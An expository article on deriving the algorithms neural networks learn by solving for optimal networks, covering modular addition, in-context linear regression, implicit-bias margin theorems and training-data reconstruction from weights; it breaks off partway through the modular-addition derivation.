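# Predicting the Algorithms Neural Networks Learn by Solving for the Optimal Network

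## What it means to derive a network's algorithm from an optimum

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps that lower the loss, a measure of error on example data. The trained network may do its task perfectly, but its procedure for turning inputs into outputs is encoded in many unlabelled weights, and nobody has written it down.

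Deriving a network's algorithm from an optimum means trying to predict, with pencil and paper, how a trained network will compute its answers. A researcher fixes a task, the network's architecture and a criterion for ranking settings of the weights, then solves for the best setting. If the solution has a recognisable form, the researcher identifies the algorithm it implements and predicts that a trained network will use the same one.

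The prediction is informative because most tasks can be solved by many algorithms. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of finding the time five hours after 9 o'clock. A person can count up hour by hour, add to get 14 and subtract 12, recall the answer from memory, or turn the hand of an imagined clock. All four methods give 2 o'clock, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the person used.

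The more familiar way to find a network's algorithm is reverse engineering, which starts with a trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this as splitting the network into components and identifying the function of each. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that they had trained on remainder arithmetic. They found sine and cosine waves in its weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes), then tested their account by deleting parts of the network. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), such work assumes that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits,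 and that the circuits together form an algorithm a person can understand.

An algorithm can be derived without training a network. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, solved for the best network on the same arithmetic task and proved that its weights must form waves. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that the best one-layer attention model on a regression task performs a single step of gradient descent.

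The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves and its ideal solution from the representations and processes that approximate that solution. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies his distinction to AI. Deriving a network's algorithm also starts by asking what the ideal solution is, but it treats the architecture as part of the problem, so the ideal solution includes its intermediate steps. The drawback is idealisation, since both proofs concern networks far simpler than the ones people use.

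### Modular addition and the discrete Fourier transform

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, here a prime. With $p = 5$, for example, 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2, and there are 25 possible input pairs. Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of $p$ entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 elsewhere. The network returns $p$ scores, one for each candidate answer $c$, and its answer is the $c$ with the highest score.

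The network that Morwani and colleagues analyse has one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron holds three lists of $p$ weights, $u$ and $v$ for the two inputs and $w$ for the output. It looks up $u(a)$ and $v(b)$, adds them, squares the sum and multiplies the result by $w(c)$. The score for $c$ is the total over all neurons:

$$f(\theta, a, b)[c] = \sum_i \big(u_i(a) + v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c),$$

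where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together.

Since each list assigns a weight to every number from 0 to $p-1$, one can ask how wave-like it is. The discrete Fourier transform answers that. For a list $f(0), \dots, f(p-1)$ and a frequency $j$ it computes

$$\hat f(j) = \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} f(k)\, e^{-2\pi i jk/p}.$$

The exponential factor is the point on the unit circle reached by turning clockwise through $jk/p$ of a full turn. If the list rises and falls in step with that rotation, the terms reinforce each other and $\hat f(j)$ is large; otherwise they cancel.

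For $p = 5$, the wave $f(k) = \cos(2\pi k/5)$ has values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Its transform at $j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$ is 0, 2.5, 0, 0, 2.5. Frequencies 1 and 4 are paired because turning forward by four fifths of a circle at each step lands on the same point as turning back by one fifth. Five points therefore allow only two distinct wave frequencies besides the constant, 1 and 2, and $p$ points allow $(p-1)/2$. A one-hot list, with a single 1 and four 0s, is the opposite extreme. Its transform has size 1 at every frequency, which is as spread out as a transform can be.

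A single-frequency neuron is one whose three lists are cosine waves of the same frequency. Cosine waves are useful because $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when $c$ is the right answer, a fact that Morwani and colleagues place at the root of the algorithm. For 3 + 4 with $p = 5$ and $k = 1$, the scores for $c = 0$ to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, with the peak at $c = 2$.

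### In-context linear regression and linear self-attention

The other task imitates the way a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) draw a new hidden list of coefficients $w$ and several random inputs $x_i$ for every prompt, then compute $y_i = w^\top x_i$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The prompt contains the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a new $x$, and the model must predict the $y$ for that $x$.

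With one-dimensional inputs, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) and the new input 2. The hidden slope is 2, so the answer is 4. Because the slope changes from prompt to prompt, a network's weights can store only a procedure for getting from the examples to a prediction, not the slope itself.

Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions of its input. Mahankali and colleagues turn each example into one token, the vector $v_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the question into a token $v_{n+1} = (x, 0)$ with a blank where the answer belongs. The layer then computes

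$$\hat v_{n+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (W_V v_j)\,\big(v_j^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, v_{n+1}\big).$$

The bracket on the right is a single number that scores how strongly example $j$ bears on the question. The key matrix $W_K$ and the query matrix $W_Q$ determine this score. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what example $j$ contributes, and the layer adds up the contributions, each multiplied by its score. Ordinary attention first passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. Linear self-attention skips that step, so its output is a polynomial in the entries of the tokens.

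Suppose the key and query matrices pass on only the $x$ part of a token, and the value matrix passes on only the $y$ part, multiplied by $\eta = 0.1$. In the prompt above, the scores are 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 2 = 6, the values are 0.2 and 0.6, and the output is 0.4 + 3.6 = 4. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples, starting from a slope of 0 with learning rate $\eta$, gives the same prediction. The step moves the slope to $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i = 2$, so the prediction for the query is 2 × 2 = 4.

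The perfect answer is partly luck, since the same weights give −2 instead of −4 for a prompt with slope −1, examples (1, −1) and (2, −2), and new input 4. An exact fit would require dividing by $\sum_i x_i^2$, which differs from prompt to prompt, and the network computes a polynomial, which can't include that division. The derived algorithm is the best one this architecture can implement, but a different architecture might implement a better one.

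### What "best" means

For regression, the criterion is the loss $L$, the squared prediction error averaged over all prompts. A global minimiser is a setting $\theta^*$ of the weights with $L(\theta^*) \le L(\theta)$ for every other setting $\theta$.

For modular addition that definition breaks down, and the reason is homogeneity. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$:

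$$f(c\theta, x) = c^{\nu} f(\theta, x).$$

The squaring network above has $\nu = 3$, with two factors from the square and one from $w$, so doubling the weights multiplies every score by 8. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, keeps falling as the right answer's score rises further above the others. Once such a network gets every sum right, larger weights always lower the loss, so no setting of the weights minimizes it.

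Researchers therefore compare networks at equal size. The margin $h(\theta)$ is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong answer, taken at the worst data point:

$$h(\theta) = \min_{(x,y)} \Big( f(\theta,x)[y] - \max_{y' \neq y} f(\theta,x)[y'] \Big).$$

A norm $\|\theta\|$ is a single number that measures the overall size of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use the Euclidean length. Morwani and colleagues mostly use the L2,3 norm, which takes the Euclidean length of each neuron's weights, cubes these lengths, adds them and takes the cube root of the sum. The normalised margin $h(\theta/\|\theta\|)$ is the margin after scaling the weights to norm 1. A max-margin network has the largest normalised margin that its architecture and the chosen norm allow.

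In the five-point example, a network that scores answers with the frequency-1 cosine has a margin of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 for all 25 sums. Frequency 2 gives the same margin, but different wrong answers score highest. A network that combines both at half strength still gives the correct answer a score of 1, but it gives every wrong answer −0.25, which raises the margin to 1.25. Halving a neuron's output also halves its cubed length, so the combined network is no larger under the L2,3 norm than either network alone, and its normalised margin is higher.

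The norm is therefore part of the optimization problem, and a different norm may favour a different network. The norm also helps to narrow the set of candidate networks. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) cites the case of linear networks, where many configurations of weights compute the same function, but the function determines the configuration if training includes a penalty on weight size.

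### From the best network to a trained one

A proof about the best network becomes a prediction about a trained one only if four things are true:

1. Someone has characterised the optimum, by proof.
2. Every optimum has the claimed structure.
3. Training ends close to an optimum.
4. The network in the analysis resembles the network of interest.

Characterising an optimum requires proving that a network is optimal, not just that it works. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives attention weights that carry out a gradient step, which proves that the layer can do it. Mahankali and colleagues then proved that essentially the same weights are a global minimiser.

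Finding one optimum is also not enough, because training might reach a different one. Both theorems cover all optima, but they leave some features undetermined. The modular addition theorem requires every frequency to appear somewhere in the network, but it does not determine which neuron gets which frequency. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), that depends on the random starting weights.

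The premise about training is the hardest to establish by examining the trained network. Margin maximisation predicts a network full of waves, but so do other theories. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) lists margin maximisation alongside three rival accounts, one of them based on the symmetry of the task, and treats a precise explanation of how the waves emerge as an open problem.

The networks analysed in theory differ greatly from the trained networks they are compared with. Morwani and colleagues analyse a network of squaring neurons with all $p^2$ sums as training data. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has attention and a different nonlinearity, and was trained on 30% of the sums for $p = 113$. Mahankali and colleagues analyse a single layer without softmax, whereas Garg and colleagues trained a standard transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights.

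Proofs address the first two of these premises. Training networks in the exact setting of a theorem tests whether they get near the optimum. Reverse engineering richer networks, up to pretrained language models, tests the premises about resemblance and training together, so when a prediction fails, it can be hard to tell which premise was false.

### Three grades of match

A trained network can match the predicted one in several senses. It matches in behaviour if the two networks give the same outputs. Garg and colleagues found a match of this kind on 20-dimensional problems, where their transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares, the standard exact method. This result doesn't show how the transformer computes its answers, since many procedures produce the least-squares answer.

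A match in weights means the same weight structure up to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged, such as reordering neurons. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that in linear self-attention, only certain products of the matrices matter, and one product can be scaled up by any factor if another is scaled down by the same factor. They correct for this before comparing trained weights with their construction.

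An algorithm matches a network's mechanism if the network computes the same intermediate steps and interventions confirm that it relies on them. When Nanda and colleagues removed the few frequencies they had identified as essential, the network's accuracy fell to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

Networks with different mechanisms can behave in nearly the same way. Morwani and colleagues build a network by hand that memorises the addition table, using two neurons for each sum. For 3 + 4, one neuron squares the sum of two indicators, "the first number is 3" and "the second number is 4", and the other squares their difference. Subtracting the second square from the first and dividing by 4 gives 1 when both indicators are 1, and 0 otherwise. With $p = 5$ this takes 50 neurons, and the network scores 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong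 one. Multiplying the scores of the two-frequency network above by 0.8 and adding 0.2 gives the same values, so a list of inputs and outputs would distinguish the two networks only by this rescaling and shift.

The two networks work differently inside. The memorising network's weights are one-hot lists, which have flat Fourier transforms. Deleting two of its neurons destroys one sum and leaves the other 24 intact, while deleting one frequency from the wave network shrinks the margin on all 25. The memorising network also does worse on the criterion. Even with its input and output weights balanced as favourably as possible, its normalised L2,3 margin is about 0.015, roughly half the maximum for $p = 5$.

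Deciding whether two networks use the same algorithm can be harder when the networks are trained. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that two similar transformers trained on modular addition used different algorithms, one that multiplies waves and one that needs only absolute values. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studied whole groups of neurons instead of single ones and concluded that the two architectures implement the same algorithm.

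## Why training should end near the optimum, and when it does not

For classifiers, the argument that training ends near an optimum relies on theorems about implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some of the networks that fit the data over others. These theorems give strong guarantees for the simplest models and weaker ones for more realistic networks. For in-context regression, the squared loss has a finite minimiser, so researchers can ask directly whether training reaches it. Some have proved that it does for linear attention.

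### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives each input $x$ a score, $w^\top x$, and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the score's sign. The margin of an example is its score times its label, $q = y\,w^\top x$, and the logistic loss is the sum of $\log(1+e^{-q})$ over the examples. For large $q$, each term is close to $e^{-q}$. The data are separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly. In that case the loss has no minimiser, as in modular addition, so gradient descent increases the length of $w$ without limit, and only the direction of $w$ can converge.

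Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it settles on the max-margin direction, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small learning rate. After $t$ steps,

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset.

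The exponential in the loss explains the result. An example contributes to the gradient with a strength of about $e^{-q}$. Suppose one example has a margin of 1 per unit length of $w$ and another has a margin of 2. When $w$ has length 10, their contributions are $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-20}$, a ratio of about 22,000 to 1. So late in training, $w$ grows almost entirely by adding multiples of the examples with the smallest margin. In a linear classifier, only the max-margin direction is a weighted sum of the examples that have the smallest margin in that direction. Losses with polynomial tails did not lead to the max-margin direction in follow-up work cited by Soudry and colleagues.

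Convergence is very slow. The loss falls as $1/t$, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one falls only as $1/\log t$, so halving the gap can require training for 100 million steps instead of 10,000. Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This is consistent with a margin that keeps growing, though held-out error is only indirect evidence about the margin.

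### A vanishing penalty on the weights

In a network with hidden layers, the argument about sums of examples no longer singles out one direction. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, avoided the problem by adding a penalty on weight size and studying the minimiser of the total instead of the training process:

$$\mathcal L_\lambda(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-q_i(\theta)}\big) + \lambda\|\theta\|^r .$$

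Their Theorem 4.1 shows that as $\lambda$ shrinks to 0, the normalised margin of the global minimiser approaches the largest possible value. The theorem covers any homogeneous network, any norm and any $r > 0$, provided that some setting of the weights classifies all the data correctly. They extend the result to more than two classes.

A network with norm $R$ and normalised margin $\gamma$ has margin $R^\nu\gamma$ by homogeneity, so the data term is roughly $\exp(-R^\nu\gamma)$. A network with a larger $\gamma$ can therefore reach the same data loss with a smaller $R$, and so a smaller penalty. In the squaring network for modular addition, where $\nu = 3$, doubling the normalised margin cuts the norm needed by about 21%. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ has to approach zero because only then do the weights become so large that the example with the smallest margin dominates the loss. At a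 fixed $\lambda$, the minimiser is generally not a max-margin solution.

This theorem allows any norm, so Morwani and colleagues use it with the L2,3 norm in the penalty and solve for the network with the largest L2,3 margin. But the theorem concerns global minimisers and does not guarantee that gradient descent finds one.

### What training itself guarantees

Lyu and Li analyze the training process without the penalty. They assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail, and that at some point in training the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. The squaring network can satisfy all three conditions. So can fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU neurons (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), as long as they have no bias terms or skip connections. Transformers have skip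 connections, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The proof tracks a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^\nu}, \qquad \mathcal L = \sum_n e^{-q_n(\theta)} .$$

The worst example dominates the sum, so $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ is close to the smallest $q_n$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $\theta$ moves at the rate $-\nabla\mathcal L$, and

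$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma = \frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)} - \nu\,\frac{\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

The falling loss produces the positive term and the growing weights produce the negative one. Homogeneity implies $\langle\theta,\nabla q_n\rangle = \nu q_n$, and every $q_n$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. Together these facts give $\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle \ge \nu\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$, and therefore

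$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; \nu\left(\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2}{\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle} - \frac{\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle}{\|\theta\|^2}\right) \ge 0 .$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. So the smoothed margin never falls, and it can stop rising only when $\theta$ and $-\nabla\mathcal L$ point the same way.

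A network in that state is close to a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_n(\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for every } n .$$

Solving this problem is the same as maximising the normalised margin, because a network that reaches margin 1 with smaller weights has a larger margin at norm 1. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions

$$\theta = \sum_n \lambda_n \nabla q_n(\theta), \qquad \lambda_n \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_n = 0 \text{ unless } q_n(\theta) = 1 .$$

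Lyu and Li proved that if the direction of the weights converges, its limit is the direction of a KKT point. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky ruled this out for homogeneous linear and ReLU networks in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020).

The theorem describes what happens if training continues forever, and the margin grows as slowly here as in the linear case. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

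### KKT points that are not optima

Every KKT point is the optimum for a linear classifier, but in a network with hidden layers a KKT point may not even be a local optimum, just as a point with zero gradient may not be. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) showed that training can end at KKT points that are not local optima.

Their main example has two ReLU neurons and two data points, $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both labelled +1. Suppose that at the start one neuron is active on both points, with a positive output weight, and the other is active on neither. The inactive neuron has zero gradient and never changes. The active neuron has to classify both points, which lie in nearly opposite directions, so it can use only the small component they share, the second coordinate. Training converges in direction to a network with input weights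 $(0, 2)$ and output weight 2 on the active neuron, and zeros on the other. This network's squared norm is 8.

If each neuron handles one point, the same margin needs a squared norm of only about 3.9. Since the network has $\nu = 2$, its normalised margin is the margin divided by the squared norm, so training ends with less than half the normalised margin available. The end point isn't a local optimum, because using the inactive neuron even slightly reduces the norm needed for the same margin. Standard random initialisation produces the conditions for this failure with a fixed positive probability, and placing the two points closer to opposite directions makes the shortfall arbitrarily large.

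Vardi and colleagues also identify cases in which the guarantee holds. Fully connected linear networks of any depth reach a global optimum. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, in the limiting network, no neuron receives an input of exactly 0 on any example. With three layers, that condition is no longer enough. Suppose each of two inputs connects to the output through its own chain of three weights, and all the weights start equal. Training on the point $(1, 1)$ then keeps the two chains equal, and the resulting squared norm is 3.78, although a single chain could produce the same output with a squared norm of 3.

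The squaring network for modular addition can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose all its neurons start as waves of frequency 1, with phases spread evenly enough that the scores depend only on $a + b - c$. The gradient then also contains only frequency 1, so training never adds the other frequency that would raise the margin for $p = 5$. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, so the network is very unlikely to get stuck this way, but Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't rule out other ways of getting stuck.

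### Very wide networks

The two-neuron example fails because no neuron starts in the right region. A network with enough neurons wouldn't have this problem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) proves this in the limit of infinitely many neurons. If the starting weights cover every direction and training converges, it converges to a global maximiser of the margin, even though the problem is not convex in the weights.

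Chizat and Bach's theorem assumes convergence, which they leave unproven, and gives no rate. Their proof requires a differentiable activation, which excludes ordinary ReLU but allows its square. It also requires each neuron's output to be homogeneous of degree 2. The neurons in Morwani and colleagues' modular-addition network have degree 3, so the theorem doesn't apply to that network at any width.

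Wei and colleagues prove a related result for the penalised loss. In an infinitely wide two-layer network, gradient descent with a little added noise comes close to a global minimum in polynomial time. The noise amounts to re-initialising a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step, so there is always a neuron near any useful direction. This result also requires degree 2.

### The optimiser selects the norm

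The results about plain gradient descent are stated in terms of the Euclidean length of the weights because gradient descent measures its steps by Euclidean length. It belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent, which take the step of a given size that lowers the loss fastest. Measuring size by the L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any weight, gives sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. Measuring it by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

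Gradient descent, sign gradient descent and coordinate descent can move in different directions even with one data point. Suppose the point is $x = (2, 1)$ with label +1, and a linear classifier starts at $w = 0$. Its score is $2w_1 + w_2$, and the negative gradient always points along $(2, 1)$, so gradient descent moves in that direction. Sign gradient descent moves along $(1, 1)$ and coordinate descent along $(1, 0)$. The table gives the margin of each direction after scaling to norm 1.

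| Direction | Margin, L2 norm | Margin, L-infinity norm | Margin, L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), gradient descent | 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| (1, 1), sign gradient descent | 2.12 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| (1, 0), coordinate descent | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each method finds the best direction for its own norm. All three classify the point correctly, but the classifier found by coordinate descent doesn't use the second input. Solving for the optimum under one norm would therefore give the wrong weights for a network trained with another method.

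Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) extended Lyu and Li's theorem to this whole family in *Flavors of Margin*. For steepest descent in any norm, with infinitely small steps, a smoothed margin in that norm never falls once the network fits the data, and any limiting direction of the weights is the direction of a KKT point of the corresponding problem. As in the original theorem, that point need not be the optimum. The proof is the one above with a general inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. They name margins after the dual norm, so the "$\ell_1$ margin" in their paper corresponds to the L-infinity norm on the weights.

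Most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative, for which the theory is less settled. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the sum of a running estimate of that gradient's size and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without the constant, Adam is close to sign gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam on a toy problem for two million epochs, and it didn't converge to the L2 max-margin direction, whereas gradient descent did. But Tsilivis and colleagues cite earlier proofs that Adam shares gradient descent's L2 bias on homogeneous networks, as well as a 2024 analysis that found the L-infinity bias in linear models.

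The stability constant can explain the disagreement. As the loss goes to 0, so do the gradients, and eventually the constant dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent. A real training run may stop long before that, which is why Tsilivis and colleagues consider the analysis without the constant arguably more realistic. Gronich and Vardi extended that analysis to smooth homogeneous networks in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) and proved that Adam is biased towards the L-infinity margin when the learning rate decays. They also proved that Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a unit, is biased towards a margin defined by a norm that combines the spectral norms of the matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

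The learning rate $\eta(t)$ has to decay fast enough, and *Watch Your Step* (2026) gives Gronich and Vardi's condition as $\eta(t) = o(t^{1/\nu - 1})$. For the squaring network, $\nu = 3$, so the learning rate must fall faster than $t^{-2/3}$ and cannot be constant. The same paper cites a 2026 result that Adam can have a different bias when it uses fixed batches than when it uses all the data at every step. For AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam, Tsilivis and colleagues cite only a recently established connection to sign gradient descent.

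For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues solved the L2,3 problem, whereas unpenalised gradient descent favours the L2 margin and Adam, under the conditions above, the L-infinity margin. Their theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network trained in either of these ways will learn waves. If one does, that is evidence that the prediction also holds under a different norm.

### Recovering training images from the weights

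Researchers can test whether a trained network satisfies the KKT conditions. These conditions imply that the weights are a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example on the margin, so someone who has only the weights could try to solve the equation for the examples. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) takes this approach.

Their method applies to a classifier with two classes. The attacker knows the architecture and the final weights $\theta$, but neither the training images nor their number. The attack starts from a set of candidate images $x_i$ with assigned labels $y_i$ and adjusts the images and their multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ until

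$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x_i)$$

holds as closely as possible. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), a follow-up, recommends more than twice as many candidates as training images, with the two labels in balance. To measure success, it compares each training image with the nearest candidate.

According to *ImpMIA* (2025), Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images. Later work extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes and to networks that reuse features from an earlier model. But *ImpMIA* also reports that all these attacks work only with small training sets, up to a few thousand examples, and with simple architectures, mostly fully connected ones. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025), which used the attack as a baseline on 500 CIFAR-10 images, notes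 that the attack targets networks whose training ensures convergence to KKT points. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) provides recovery guarantees for networks of finite width.

Recovering real training images is strong evidence that these networks come close to satisfying the KKT equation for the L2 norm, since weights unrelated to the equation would be unlikely to yield recognisable images. It is not evidence that the networks reach the largest margin, because the poor solution in the two-neuron example satisfies the same equation. Failing to recover some images doesn't count against the theory, because examples off the margin have $\lambda_i = 0$ and drop out of the equation.

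Even an exact solution to the attack's equation may not be the real training set. For the single point $(2, 1)$, labelled +1, the shortest weight vector with margin 1 is $(0.4, 0.2)$. The two points $(2.5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, both labelled +1, have the same max-margin solution, so an attacker can't tell from the weights which dataset produced them. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) analyses the attack in these terms, calling any collection of inputs that satisfies the equation a KKT set. The real training data are only one such set, so an attack can fail even on a network that sits exactly at a KKT point.

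## The derivation for modular addition

Morwani and colleagues look for the squaring network with the largest normalised L2,3 margin when the data are all $p^2$ sums. By Wei and colleagues' theorem, the best network's margin approaches this maximum as the L2,3 penalty shrinks to zero. The margin is awkward to maximise directly because it is the smallest gap over $p^2$ sums, and each gap depends on the highest of $p-1$ wrong scores. The proof replaces the smallest gap and the highest wrong score with averages, which reduces the problem to a single neuron. It then shows that in the best network all the gaps are equal and all the wrong answers tie, so averaging does not change the maximum.

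### The certificate pair

For a network $\theta$, let $g(\theta, a, b)$ be the score of the correct answer to $a + b$ minus the highest wrong score. The margin $h(\theta)$ is the smallest $g$ over all sums. Let $q$ be a probability distribution over the sums. The average of $g$ under $q$ is at least $h(\theta)$, and it equals $h(\theta)$ if $q$ puts all its probability on the sums where $g$ is smallest.

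A certificate pair is a network $\theta^*$ and a distribution $q^*$ that are each optimal against the other:

1. $q^*$ puts probability only on sums where $g(\theta^*, a, b)$ is smallest.
2. $\theta^*$ has the highest average $g$ under $q^*$ of all networks with norm at most 1.

If such a pair exists, $\theta^*$ is a max-margin network. For any other network $\theta$ with norm at most 1,

$$h(\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb E_{q^*}[g(\theta)] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{q^*}[g(\theta^*)] \;=\; h(\theta^*).$$

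The first step holds because a minimum can't exceed an average, the second is condition 2, and the third is condition 1.

Any way of finding the pair is valid, including guessing. Morwani and colleagues guess that $q^*$ is uniform, with probability $1/p^2$ on every sum, because the dataset is symmetric. Suppose we shift the list $u$ by $s$ places, $v$ by $t$ places and $w$ by $s + t$ places, wrapping around at the ends. The norm stays the same, and the new network treats each sum as the old one treated some other sum. So no sum is inherently harder than the rest. This argument holds only if the dataset contains all $p^2$ sums, because otherwise a shift can turn a training sum into an absent one.

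### From a whole network to one neuron

Even with $q$ fixed, the average of $g$ doesn't split into separate contributions from the neurons, since which wrong answer scores highest depends on all of them together. Morwani and colleagues therefore replace the highest wrong score with a weighted average of the wrong scores. For modular addition they use equal weights:

$$g'(\theta,a,b) = f(\theta,a,b)[a+b] - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{c\neq a+b} f(\theta,a,b)[c].$$

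$g'$ is called the class-weighted margin. It is never smaller than $g$, because an average can't exceed a maximum, and the two are equal exactly when all the wrong answers tie.

In the earlier example with $p = 5$, the frequency-1 cosine has a true margin of 0.69, but its scores for wrong answers average −0.25, so its class-weighted margin is 1.25. The half-strength combination of frequencies 1 and 2 has the same class-weighted margin, but its wrong answers tie, so its true margin is also 1.25.

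So the substitution is safe if the network that maximises the average of $g'$ also makes the wrong answers tie. In that case

$$\mathbb E[g(\theta)] \le \mathbb E[g'(\theta)] \le \mathbb E[g'(\theta^*)] = \mathbb E[g(\theta^*)],$$

and condition 2 of the certificate holds for the original $g$.

The advantage of $g'$ is that it is linear in the scores, and the scores are sums over neurons. Let $\psi(\omega)$ be the contribution of a neuron with weights $\omega = (u, v, w)$ to the average of $g'$. A neuron multiplies three weights together, so a neuron of Euclidean length $r$ contributes $r^3$ times as much as it would at length 1. If $\Psi$ is the largest contribution possible at length 1, then

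$$\mathbb E[g'(\theta)] = \sum_i r_i^3\,\psi\!\left(\frac{\omega_i}{r_i}\right) \;\le\; \Psi \sum_i r_i^3 \;\le\; \Psi.$$

The last step uses the norm constraint. An L2,3 norm of at most 1 means that the cubed lengths sum to at most 1. A network reaches the bound only if the cubed lengths sum to exactly 1 and every neuron with nonzero weights is a rescaled copy of a best possible neuron. The task is now to find the best possible neurons.

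### A neuron's margin as a sum over frequencies

Define

$$\eta(\delta) = \mathbb E_{a,b}\big[(u(a)+v(b))^2\, w(a+b-\delta)\big],$$

the average score that the neuron gives to the answer $\delta$ places below the correct one. Its contribution is then $\eta(0)$ minus the average of $\eta(\delta)$ over the $p - 1$ nonzero values of $\delta$.

Expanding the square produces three terms, $u(a)^2 w$, $v(b)^2 w$ and $2u(a)v(b)w$. If we hold $a$ fixed and let $b$ run through all $p$ values, the argument of $w$ also runs through all $p$ values. The average of $u(a)^2\,w(a+b-\delta)$ over all $a$ and $b$ is therefore the mean of $u^2$ times the mean of $w$, whatever $\delta$ is, which means this term adds the same average amount to the correct answer and the wrong ones. The same is true of the $v(b)^2 w$ term, so only $2u(a)v(b)w$ can separate the correct answer from the wrong ones.

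The next step writes each list as a sum of waves, using the inverse of the discrete Fourier transform:

$$u(a) = \frac1p\sum_{j=0}^{p-1}\hat u(j)\,e^{2\pi i ja/p}.$$

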